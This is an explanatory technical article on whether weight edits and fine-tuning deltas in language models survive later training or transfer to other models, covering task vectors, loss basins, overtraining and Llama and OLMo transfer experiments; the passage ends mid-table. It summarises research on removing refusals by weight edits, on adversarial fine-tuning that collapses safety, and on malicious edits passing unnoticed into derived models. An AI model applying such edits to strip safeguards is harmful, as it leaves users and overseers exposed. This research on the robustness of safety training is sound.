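# When Changes Made to a Model's Weights Survive Later Training or Transfer to Other Models

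## What a weight edit is, and what it means for one to survive or transfer

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Changing them can make a model follow instructions, decline dangerous requests, stop declining them, or name a different person as head of a company. A weight edit is a deliberate change of this sort. Some edits are made by training the model further, and others by changing the weights directly with a short calculation.

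Edited models rarely stay unchanged. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, and train it further, and nobody can recall the weights after release (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Developers also release new versions, and people then want to carry old changes over to them. So it matters whether an edit still works after more training, and whether it works on a different model. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) describes a dilemma: if later training erases edits, people who corrected a model have to correct it again after every round, but if edits survive, a malicious one can pass unnoticed into every model built on the tampered one.

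### Where the weights come from

Training uses a measure of how badly the model is doing, called the loss. For a language model, the loss is low when the model gave high probability to the token that came next. Each training step computes which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in those directions. This procedure is called gradient descent.

Pre-training uses an enormous body of general text. Fine-tuning continues from the resulting weights on a much smaller and more specific dataset. For example, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI pre-trained its models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then on 50 or 100 billion more to teach them to handle long documents. Later stages turned the models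 into assistants by training them on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then on problems where a program can check the result. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the stages up to and including long documents took about 47 days, and the assistant stages took about 9.

A checkpoint is the saved weights at one point in this process. The institute released the intermediate checkpoints as well as the final ones, so outsiders can test a change on the same model at different stages of training. Continued pre-training means training a pre-trained model further on large amounts of general or domain-specific text, before any instruction tuning.

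Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. The common cheaper method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries; at rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together have 65,536. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the size of a saved fine-tune from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and adapting only two kinds of matrix. After training, one can add $BA$ to $W_0$ and store the sum, then subtract $BA$ later to recover $W_0$.

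### The weight delta

That subtraction works for any edit. The weight delta is the difference, parameter by parameter, between the changed model and the model it came from:

$$\delta = \theta_{\text{changed}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

Here $\theta$ is a single list of all the model's weights. The base model is whichever model the delta starts from or is added to, and it may already have had chat or safety training.

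Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea of treating this difference as an object in its own right in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, and called it a task vector. Later papers also use the terms diff vector and chat vector. Scaling a delta by any factor $\lambda$ and adding it to a model's weights gives a new model $\theta + \lambda\delta$. If $\theta$ is the delta's own base, $\lambda = 1$ gives back the fine-tuned model exactly. A smaller positive $\lambda$ applies part of the change, and a negative one moves the weights in the opposite direction.

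Subtracting a delta often works, even though a network is far from linear. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments until 57% of its outputs counted as toxic, then subtracted the resulting delta from the original model. The original model's rate of toxic output fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while its perplexity on a control text (a measure of how poorly it predicts the text) rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random delta of the same size changed neither number, which rules out the possibility that any change of that size would have reduced toxicity.

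The method requires models that share an architecture, because otherwise their parameters do not pair up. In every experiment, Ilharco and colleagues combined only models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model, so their results do not show what a delta does to a model with a different training history.

Fine-tuning is one source of deltas. Another is to write a direction into the weight matrices. As a model processes text it produces lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, and some behaviours correspond roughly to one direction in the space of those lists. To find it, researchers average the activations over prompts that bring the behaviour out, average them again over prompts that do not, and subtract. With $d$ as that direction, scaled to length one, the edit is

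$$W' = W - a\,dd^{\top}W$$

The term $d^{\top}W$ measures how strongly the matrix writes along $d$, and the edit removes a fraction $a$ of it. A plus sign strengthens the behaviour instead. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) used the minus sign to suppress refusals and the plus sign to make answers shorter. The delta is $-a\,dd^{\top}W$ or $+a\,dd^{\top}W$, and applying it requires no training.

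Finally, knowledge editing aims to change individual facts. The user supplies a statement the model should treat as true, and an algorithm changes some of the weights so that the model produces it. Among the methods that Cheng and colleagues test, MEMIT can insert thousands of facts at once, AlphaEdit restricts the weight change to directions that should not affect other knowledge, and MEND uses a small auxiliary network to compute the change.

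### Present in the weights, visible in behaviour, usable elsewhere

Saying that an edit "lasts" could mean that the delta is still present in the weights, that the model still shows the edited behaviour when tested, or that the delta works on another model. In the experiments below, survival means that the edited model still shows the edited behaviour after further training. Transfer means that a delta made on one model produces the same behaviour when added to another.

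A model with three weights is enough to distinguish these. Suppose it multiplies each weight by a corresponding input signal, adds the results to get a refusal score, and refuses a request when the score is above 1. A harmful request has the signals (1, 7, 0), and a harmless one has (0, 0, 1).

The base model has weights (2, 0, −1). It gives the harmful request a score of 2 and refuses it, and gives the harmless one a score of −1 and answers it. Someone removes the refusal by adding the delta (−2, 0, 0). A later user fine-tunes the edited model on data that happens to include a refusal of the harmful request, with a target score of 2. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the signal it multiplies, so $w_2$ moves seven times as far as $w_1$, and $w_3$ does not change.

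| Stage | Weights | Score on harmful request | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (2, 0, −1) | 2 | declines |
| After the edit | (0, 0, −1) | 0 | complies |
| After later training | (0.04, 0.28, −1) | 0.04 + 7 × 0.28 = 2 | declines |

The edit subtracted 2 from $w_1$, and training restored 0.04, or 2% of that. The value of $w_1$ alone would suggest that the edit survived nearly intact, yet the model declines exactly as it did before the edit. The reverse can also happen. At (2, −0.3, −1), $w_1$ is back at its original value, but the score is −0.1 and the model complies.

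Real models show much the same pattern as the table. Glass and colleagues suppressed refusal in five open-weight models and then fine-tuned them on general instruction data, of which they estimate about 0.1% were refusals. They scored behaviour by preservation, the share of the edit's effect that remains. Llama 3.1 8B had a refusal rate (the share of harmful requests a model declines) of 0.96 before the edit, 0.01 after it and 0.51 after fine-tuning, which gives a preservation of (0.96 − 0.51) / (0.96 − 0.01), or 0.47. They scored the weights by restoration, the share of the removed component that fine-tuning restored, which averaged 0.4% over all their runs. The toy model would score 0 on preservation and 2% on restoration.

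Transfer can also fail because the target model orders its units differently. If we swap the first and third units of the toy base model, its weights become (−1, 0, 2), the harmful request becomes (0, 7, 1) and the harmless one becomes (1, 0, 0). Every score stays the same, so the two models behave identically. But adding (−2, 0, 0) now leaves the harmful score at 2, because it changes the weight that handles harmless requests. Units in real networks can also be reordered without changing the output, a property called permutation symmetry. This is one reason to doubt that deltas will transfer between models trained separately from scratch. On a related model that keeps the original order, with weights (1.8, 0.1, −1), the same delta lowers the harmful score from 2.5 to 0.5, as intended.

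Successive versions of a model are the obvious candidates for such relatives. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, write the hypothesis as

$$m_s' - m_s \approx m_t' - m_t$$

where $m_s$ and $m_t$ are the source and target base models and the primes mark their fine-tuned versions. If it holds, adding the source's delta to $m_t$ should give roughly the model that fine-tuning $m_t$ would have produced. When they added the instruction-tuning delta of Llama 3.0 8B to the pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B, its score on an instruction-following test rose from 36.4 to 83.3, against 80.5 for Meta's own instruction-tuned 3.1.

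### Loss barriers and linear mode connectivity

What would make two models close enough relatives? Distance alone is a poor guide, since the swapped toy model is some way from the original and computes the same thing. The usual test is to walk in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and watch the loss. At each point on the way the model is a mixture, $(1-\alpha)\theta_A + \alpha\theta_B$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. The loss barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the average loss of the two ends:

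$$\max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} L\big((1-\alpha)\theta_A + \alpha\theta_B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\theta_A) + L(\theta_B)\big)$$

Suppose model A has a loss of 2.0, model B has a loss of 2.2, and the worst mixture of their weights has a loss of 2.9. The two models' losses average 2.1, so the barrier is 2.9 − 2.1 = 0.8. Two models are linearly mode connected when the barrier is close to zero.

Definitions vary a little, so anyone comparing numbers across papers should check which one each paper uses. Crisostomi (2026) gives the formula above in *Model Merging*, for ends with about equal loss. That condition is needed because the formula would return 0.1 even if the loss climbed smoothly from 2.0 to 2.2 with no hump. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, subtract the loss at the worse end instead of the average, which gives 0 in the smooth case and 0.7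 in the example.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) introduced this form of the test in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measuring classification error instead of loss. They trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the data in a different random order. When the copies split at the very start, the error on the line between them rose to the level of random guessing for every network except a very small one. The barrier disappeared when the copies split later, after 3% of training for a small network called ResNet-20 and after about 20% for the larger ResNet-50. (They counted anything under two percentage points of error as no barrier, to allow for noise.) A period of shared training therefore seems to determine which region the copies end up in.

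Language models fine-tuned from the same base model have all of their pre-training in common. Song and Zheng call this shared start the most important factor for connectivity in such models, because fine-tuning moves the weights relatively little and the hidden units keep the roles that pre-training gave them. The way the models are trained also matters. In *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025) averaged pairs of image classifiers that were about equally accurate. Averaging raised accuracy by a median of 1.2 points when training had used a high learning rate (the size of each step), but by only 0.2 points when it had used a low one.

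The barrier is only indirect evidence about weight edits, for two reasons. First, adding a delta made on A to B produces $\theta_B + \delta$, which generally does not lie on the line between A and B, so a low barrier makes transfer more plausible only if we also assume that the same step has a similar effect from both starting points. Second, the loss is an average over a lot of text, most of it unrelated to the edit. For two of their five models, Glass and colleagues tuned the refusal edit to disturb predictions on harmless prompts as little as possible, and a change like that could easily go unnoticed in a loss measured on ordinary text. This is why basins are of interest. A basin is a region of weight space within which a particular capability or behaviour stays nearly constant, and *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) measures basins separately for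 skills such as coding and for safety.

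## Measured basins: how far weights can move before behaviour changes

When an experiment splits one training run into two, copies that separate late have less training left in which to drift apart, and that alone might make the barrier between them vanish. Frankle and colleagues checked this by giving each copy a full-length run after the split, with the learning-rate schedule reset to its beginning. For both networks they tried, the barriers were the same as before. So the starting point matters, and the length of the training that follows seems to matter much less.

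Fine-tuning a pre-trained model twice amounts to splitting a training run in two very late. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took an image classifier pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned it twice on each of several new tasks, including chest X-rays and quick hand-drawn sketches. They generally found no barrier between the two fine-tuned models, and some mixtures of their weights did slightly better than either model. When they trained both models from random weights instead, they found clear barriers, even if both runs started from the same random weights.

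On clip-art images, the two fine-tuned models ended 178 units apart in straight-line distance over all weights, and the two trained from scratch ended 822 apart. On X-rays, the distances were much more similar, 200 and 255, but only the models trained from scratch had a barrier between them.

Neyshabur and colleagues also defined a basin as a region where most straight lines between points stay inside the region, the loss is nearly constant throughout, and the loss rises just beyond the edge. On their account, the weights are outside the final basin early in pre-training and enter it later in pre-training. This would explain why fine-tuning from somewhat earlier checkpoints did not reduce accuracy. It also suggests that a weight delta measured on a finished model might not suit a very early checkpoint of the same run.

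### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) applies the idea to the safety of language models. It describes adding random changes of growing size to the weights of four open models, and introduces the term "safety basin" for the region of weights in which a model stays safe. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, by Huanran Chen and colleagues, extends the method to several abilities at once.

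Chen and colleagues used the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. They tested general knowledge, school mathematics, coding and safety. The safety test used AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Each answer scored 1 if it was correct or safe and 0 otherwise. They chose a direction $\delta$ in weight space and recorded the model's scores at weights $\theta + \alpha\delta$ as $\alpha$ grew.

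For a random direction, each entry of $\delta$ comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, so $\alpha$ is the typical change to a single weight. As $\alpha$ increased, the scores stayed almost level at first and then collapsed. Qwen's knowledge and mathematics scores did not change up to $\alpha = 0.0015$. Its coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 by $\alpha = 0.003$, to 0.45 by $\alpha = 0.005$ and to zero by $\alpha = 0.006$.

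Basin size varies by ability and by model. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was as large as the general-capability basin, and the coding basin was smaller. In Mistral, the safety basin was much smaller than the general one, so one would expect fine-tuning to damage its refusals sooner than its general knowledge. Basins were also wider in larger Qwen models. The 0.5-billion-parameter model had hardly any flat region, and the 32-billion model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's.

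A handful of random directions might be unrepresentative, so Chen and colleagues drew 100,000 samples and computed a statistical lower bound. They concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave Qwen's AdvBench score at its best value at a scale of $\sigma = 0.01$ ($\sigma$ plays the same role as $\alpha$), and more than 65% do at 0.02. The margin of error is only about a quarter of a percentage point. The scale is less certain. Elsewhere the paper puts the size of the same safety basin at 0.003 and, in one place, 0.03, and in its raw results the safety score is constant only up to 0.001. The flat region is real, but its edge could be several times nearer than 0.01.

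Chen and colleagues searched for the direction that did the most damage, using steps the same length as the random ones. They found no flat region in that direction. In all three models, every score collapsed at the smallest step they plotted.

Fine-tuning falls somewhere in between, and where it falls depends on the data. They compared three fine-tuning directions for Qwen:

- For benign fine-tuning, they used the step from the chat model to the developer's own long-context version. Safety held up for about as far as it did in random directions.
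- For ordinary fine-tuning, they trained for one pass over Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. The basins became narrower and their sides steeper.
- For adversarial fine-tuning, they trained on AdvBench for ten steps, and the model soon began its answers with "Sure, here is". Safety collapsed after a short distance in this direction, while knowledge, mathematics and coding held up.

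Training on data that looks harmless can also move the weights in a direction where behaviour changes quickly. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Chen and colleagues compared the directions in which training on insecure and secure code moves the weights. The safety basin was much narrower in the insecure-code direction, while the knowledge basin was about equally wide in both.

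### Why a short step can do more damage than a long one

Chen and colleagues also measured how far various kinds of training had moved the weights. The random step is included for comparison.

| Change to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model | Distance |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on AdvBench | 0.071 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 0.000003 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 0.00001 | 3.14 |
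| Difference between base and chat versions | 25.98 |
| Long-context version of the chat model | 152.06 |
| Random step with $\sigma = 0.003$ | 250.99 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model, made from Qwen2.5-Math | 358.99 |

The developer's long-context training moved the weights about 2,000 times as far as the AdvBench run did, yet the AdvBench direction is the dangerous one for refusals. (Chen and colleagues describe all common fine-tuning as staying within the basin's radius of 251, although the DeepSeek model in their own table lies beyond it.)

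A model can tolerate a random step of length 251 and still be vulnerable to a tiny one because, in a high-dimensional space, a random step is almost at right angles to any particular direction chosen in advance. Changing 7 billion weights by about 0.003 each gives a total length of 0.003 × √7,000,000,000, or about 251, but typically moves the model only about 0.003 along any such direction. Fine-tuning's whole length lies in one direction, so the AdvBench run moved the model about 24 times as far along that direction as the random step typically would.

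The same geometry limits what anyone can prove from the existence of a basin. Chen and colleagues apply a theorem from earlier work on adversarial robustness. Let $p$ be a model's score, averaged over random noise of size $\sigma$ in its weights. If training then moves the weights by a distance $D$ in any direction whatever, the new averaged score $p'$ satisfies

$$p' \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{D}{\sigma}\right)$$

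where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $p = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.003$, a move of 0.003 leaves a score of at least 0.61, and a move of 0.01 guarantees only 0.02. All the fine-tuning runs in the table went further than that. The theorem is correct but says nothing useful about them, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning lies outside the guaranteed region.

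One experiment tested whether a wide basin protects a model in practice by comparing two 127-million-parameter models. One was pre-trained with random noise added to its weights at each step, to widen its basin, and the other was pre-trained in the usual way. After both were fine-tuned on Alpaca, loss on the original web text had risen from 2.97 to 3.37 for the noise-trained model and from 2.94 to 3.49 for the other.

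This supports the idea that tolerance of noise reduces forgetting, though the relationship is looser than the "strict correspondence" the paper describes. A comparison model trained with a form of dropout (another way of injecting noise) tolerated large random changes better than the usual model, with a loss of 4.97 against 7.41. But when both were fine-tuned on a different collection of web text, the dropout model's loss was higher at the same large distance, at 10.42 against 8.53.

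### The effect of right-or-wrong scoring

Whether these basins have a flat floor depends on how one measures them. When Chen and colleagues scored Qwen by the likelihood it gave to answers, the curve was smooth, with no flat floor. They give this as the main reason *Navigating the Safety Landscape* describes a more gradual decline.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.70 and a wrong one 0.30, and always outputs the likelier of the two. If a change to the weights lowers the 0.70 to 0.55, the loss on that answer rises from 0.36 to 0.60, but the output and the score of 1 stay the same. A further change that lowers the probability to 0.49 makes the model output the wrong answer, which lowers the score to 0. On a right-or-wrong test, the model therefore seems unaffected until it suddenly fails, even though the probability was falling all along.

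Chen and colleagues argue that this threshold does not fully explain the basins. Inside them, a model often worded its answers differently while the final answer stayed correct, even when it always chose the likeliest next token. This is good evidence that the ability itself is stable under small changes, but it doesn't show how close the model is to the edge of the basin. Two models that both refuse every harmful request before further training may be at very different distances from the edge, and their refusal rates would be identical.

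### Longer pre-training and the learning rate

Chen and colleagues found that the basin of their 127-million-parameter model widened throughout pre-training, and suggested that training past the usual stopping point might make a model more robust. Springer, Goyal and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025).

They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens performed better than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it performed worse, by up to 3% on an instruction-following test and about 2% on a reasoning test. They did not find this reversal in OLMo-7B pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

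To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pre-trained small models from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more tokens a model had been trained on, the more the noise worsened its predictions. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern, which they call progressive sensitivity. At first the base model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so longer pre-training still gives a better model after the weights change. Eventually sensitivity grows faster, and further pre-training makes the changed model worse. This happens sooner when the changes are larger.

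A simplified model shows why this might happen. Springer and colleagues analyse a linear network with two layers, each a $d \times d$ matrix, that learns the features of its task one at a time, largest first. Learning a feature of strength $s$ lowers the loss by $s^2$. It also gives noise another way to do harm. If someone adds noise of standard deviation $\gamma$ to every weight, the new feature adds $2d\gamma^2 s$ to the expected loss. The net effect is

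$$(2d\gamma^2 - s)\,s$$

With $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the term $2d\gamma^2$ equals 2. Learning a feature of strength 3 removes 9 from the noisy network's loss and adds 6, for a net reduction of 3. Learning a feature of strength 1 removes 1 and adds 2, for a net increase of 1.

The disagreement with Chen and colleagues may come mostly from differences in the amount of training. They trained on about 160 tokens per parameter, eight times the common rule of thumb of 20. Springer and colleagues' main small model, with 30 million parameters, was trained on about 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter. OLMo-1B began to degrade at roughly 2,500, and OLMo-7B had reached only about 430 when the data ended. A basin could widen early and narrow much later, though nobody seems to have followed a single model through both phases.

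*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) points instead to the learning rate, which developers usually lower towards the end of pre-training. A lower learning rate lets the weights settle in a steeper valley. For a valley with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, where $h$ is the steepness of the sides, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ takes $w$ to $(1 - \eta h)w$. The weight $w$ moves closer to the bottom of the valley, at $w = 0$, only if $h$ is below $2/\eta$. This limit is 20 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 200 at 0.01.

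Real language models are trained with more complicated optimizers, so Rofin and colleagues tested the idea on two models whose developers had held the learning rate constant for most of pre-training and then reduced it. Sensitivity to noise stayed flat during the constant phase and rose sharply during the reduction. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the loss of general ability from fine-tuning jumped at the same point. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Reducing the learning rate also can't be the full explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero for all their small models, and sensitivity still grew with the number of training tokens.

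The learning rate of the later fine-tuning also matters. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at various learning rates and compared them at points where they fitted the new data equally well. The models trained at higher rates had lost more of their general ability. An edit might therefore survive fine-tuning at a low learning rate but not at a high one, even with the same data and the same training loss.

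### Barriers between fine-tuned models

Fine-tuned models that begin in one basin might leave it with enough training. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) trained separate LoRA additions for each of five domains, including mathematics and safety, on Qwen 3.5 models of 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. They saved each addition at points from a quarter of its best training duration to five times that, when it was badly overfitted. The average barrier between pairs grew steadily but was still below 0.35 at the end. The researchers suggest that the low rank of the LoRA additions keeps the models within the pre-trained basin.

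That may be right, but 0.35 is not close to zero. If the loss is in natural-log units, as usual, it corresponds to about 40% higher perplexity. The barrier also doesn't predict how often the merged model refuses. A plain average of the five 4-billion-parameter models refused 25.5% of harmful requests when Kozodoi and colleagues used the versions trained for the best duration, and 6% when they used those trained five times as long. TIES, which drops small weight changes and resolves conflicts of sign before combining the rest, gave 53.5% and 64%. Both methods combined the same models, so the barriers between them were the same.

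The training recipe also affects whether separately trained models are compatible. Zhang and colleagues, whose results on learning rates appear above, found that several settings act through a single quantity, the amount of random noise in the training steps. For a given dataset it is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\eta}{B(1-\mu)}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $B$ the number of examples per step and $\mu$ the momentum (how much of the previous steps' direction carries over). Averaging two image classifiers helped most at a moderate level of noise and hardly at all when there was too little or too much. With weight deltas from a pre-trained model, moderately high noise gave the best combinations, but those deltas combined less well with deltas trained at a different noise level. So a shared base model may not be enough for two deltas to work together.

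### What linear connection implies about mechanisms

Two models can give the same answers on every ordinary test and still work differently inside. For example, one image classifier might recognise a boat by its shape and another by the water around it. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's mechanisms by the input changes that don't affect its performance. Replacing the background affects a classifier that relies on the water but not one that relies on shape. Two models are mechanistically similar if they are unaffected by the same changes.

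Their main conjecture is that if no straight low-loss path joins two models, even after allowing for symmetries such as reordering units, the models must use different mechanisms. They prove it for a simplified case with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger image classifiers. But models with different mechanisms can sometimes be linearly connected, as in simple linear regression, where any mixture of two exact solutions is also a solution. The absence of such a path is therefore good evidence that two models work differently, but its presence is only weak evidence that they work alike.

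Lubana and colleagues trained classifiers on images with a small added box whose position indicated the correct label, so the classifiers learned to rely on the box. They then fine-tuned the classifiers on images without boxes. At small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned model usually stayed linearly connected to the original and kept relying on the box. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two models, and the fine-tuned model stopped relying on the box.

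They also devised a method that deliberately creates a barrier. It rewards high loss on the line between the new weights and the original ones, and pulls the internal representations of images with and without boxes closer together. The table gives accuracy on ten-class images for a model first trained with boxes in 60% of its images, then fine-tuned on 2,500 clean examples.

| Test images | Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | Fine-tuning with a deliberate barrier |
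|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position that matches the label | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Matching box on an unrelated image | 83.4% | 8.75% |

The two models look almost the same on clean images. Only the tests with boxes show that ordinary fine-tuning left the old behaviour in place. Similarly, a language model could pass every test on its new task and still return to a behaviour from before the fine-tuning when given certain prompts.

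### Four predictions

Taken together, these findings suggest four predictions about language models.

1. **Training that stays within a behaviour's basin preserves the behaviour.** The basin must be the one for that behaviour, since the regions for safety, coding and general knowledge differ in size. To test this fairly, one has to measure the basin before the further training. Otherwise any loss of the behaviour can be explained afterwards by saying that the weights must have left it.

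2. **Weight deltas transfer between linearly connected checkpoints.** Transfer should be most reliable late in a single training run and less so from early checkpoints. The public checkpoints of OLMo 2 allow a direct test. A failure between well-connected checkpoints would count against the earlier assumption that the same step has a similar effect from both.

3. **Deltas fail to transfer between separately initialised models unless someone first aligns the weights.** Aligning them means reordering one network's units to match the other's, a procedure called re-basin. Crisostomi uses this kind of alignment to make it meaningful to average networks that started from different random weights. It may not always be enough: when Lubana and colleagues reordered the units of two classifiers that relied on different cues, the barrier between them remained.

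4. **Distance alone does not settle whether an edit survives.** A long stretch of training can leave a behaviour intact if it moves the weights in flat directions, and a few steps can remove it if they go in a steep one. The content of the later training data should therefore predict survival better than the size of the weight change does.

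## Fine-tuning moved between versions of Llama 3 and OLMo 2

Lin and colleagues tested whether weight deltas transfer between linearly connected checkpoints. This requires several models with a shared history, and they used two groups of them. They first swapped instruction tuning between two releases of Meta's Llama. They then moved maths fine-tuning among five checkpoints of a single OLMo 2 training run, where they could fine-tune every checkpoint the same way.

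### Instruction tuning swapped between two Llama releases

Meta released both Llama 3.0 8B and Llama 3.1 8B in pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions, so each delta is the instruction-tuned weights minus the pre-trained weights. Lin and colleagues added each release's delta to the other release's pre-trained model without further training. In the table of their results, GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, MATH of competition problems, ARC-C of school science questions, GPQA of graduate-level science questions and MMLU of general-knowledge questions. IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. All scores are percentages.

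| Test | Llama 3.0, pre-trained | Llama 3.0, Meta's instruction tuning | Llama 3.0 + delta from 3.1 | Llama 3.1, pre-trained | Llama 3.1, Meta's instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 + delta from 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 81.1 | 82.8 | 56.6 | 86.5 | 79.8 |
| MATH | 17.3 | 28.8 | 44.7 | 19.3 | 50.3 | 29.9 |
| ARC-C | 79.7 | 82.4 | 83.0 | 79.2 | 83.8 | 82.9 |
| GPQA | 22.3 | 31.5 | 25.9 | 21.9 | 31.3 | 32.6 |
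| MMLU | 66.7 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 72.9 | 65.1 |
| IFEval | 34.5 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 36.4 | 80.5 | 83.3 |

Adding the delta from Llama 3.0 to the pre-trained Llama 3.1 produced a model that scored 2.8 points higher than Meta's own instruction-tuned 3.1 on IFEval, which tests instruction following, though without margins of error this lead may be chance. The delta also raised the GSM8K score from 56.6 to 79.8. On MATH, the new model scored 29.9, far below the 50.3 of Meta's instruction-tuned model.

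The delta did nearly as much for Llama 3.1 as it does for its own base model, so this shortfall doesn't mean the transfer failed. It raised the MATH score of Llama 3.0 by 11.5 points and that of Llama 3.1 by 10.6. The delta from 3.1 added 31.0 points to its own base and 27.4 to Llama 3.0. Meta's instruction tuning for 3.1 evidently improved the model's maths much more than the tuning for 3.0 did, and a delta from the earlier release can't contain that improvement. Comparing the result with the target's official model therefore mixes up how well the delta transferred with how good it was to begin with.

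Most of the deltas change scores on the new base model by nearly as much as on their own base. The clearest exception is GPQA, where the 3.1 delta adds 9.4 points to Llama 3.1 but only 3.6 to Llama 3.0. Side effects also transfer. The 3.0 delta lowers MMLU scores by 1.8 points on Llama 3.0 and by 1.7 on Llama 3.1.

Deltas that combine several stages of training also worked. The Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 3, an instruction-tuned model, from Llama 3.1 and released its weights after each stage. Lin and colleagues added the deltas to the pre-trained Llama 3.0. The delta from training on example answers brought its IFEval score to 69.1, and the delta that also includes training on pairs of better and worse answers brought it to 82.9. Tülu 3 itself scored 72.0 and 81.7 at those stages. A Tülu 3.1 delta that includes reinforcement learning raised the GSM8K score from 55.6 to 85.8, compared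 with 89.9 for Tülu 3.1 itself. The November 2025 version of their paper also reports that the Llama 3.0 delta raised Llama 3.1's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, by 15.7 points.

In all of these cases, the two base models were about equally capable. The pre-trained Llama 3.0 and 3.1 differ by at most two points on each of the six tests, so both had to learn the same things from instruction tuning.

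### Turkish, Malagasy and Sinhala

In languages where the two releases differ more, the outcome depended on what the newer model could already do. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama 3.0 separately on about 14,600 Malagasy, 14,500 Sinhala and 16,700 Turkish examples. They added each delta to the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 and tested the results on Global MMLU, a translated set of four-option general-knowledge questions.

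| Model | Malagasy | Sinhala | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 23.1 | 23.3 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct, fine-tuned on the language | 30.8 | 29.0 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 27.6 | 33.0 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct + delta from 3.0 | 32.3 | 32.3 | 43.2 |

The Turkish delta raised Llama 3.1 by 15.5 points, exactly matching the score of the model the delta came from. The Malagasy delta added 4.7 points, a real gain from a low starting score, given that guessing would score about 25%. The Sinhala delta had added 5.7 points to Llama 3.0, but it lowered Llama 3.1 slightly, from 33.0 to 32.3. Llama 3.1 was already better at Sinhala than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0.

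So a developer can predict whether an old language delta is worth reusing by comparing the new release's score with the old fine-tuned model's. If the new release already scores higher, adding the delta probably won't help. This rule is based on only three languages, but the same consideration also matters in the OLMo experiment.

### Every delta on every checkpoint

OLMo 2 7B had two pre-training stages. Stage 1 used general web text. Stage 2, or mid-training, used high-quality web text and specialised data meant to improve the model's science and maths. Lin and colleagues took three checkpoints from stage 1, at 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps (the end of the stage), and two from stage 2, at 6,000 and 12,000 steps into that stage.

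They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same set of about 220,000 maths problems with worked solutions, then subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to get five deltas. They added each delta to each of the other checkpoints. Each row of the table gives one checkpoint's GSM8K scores when unchanged, with each delta added, and after direct fine-tuning.

| | No change | + delta 1 | + delta 2 | + delta 3 | + delta 4 | + delta 5 | Direct fine-tuning |
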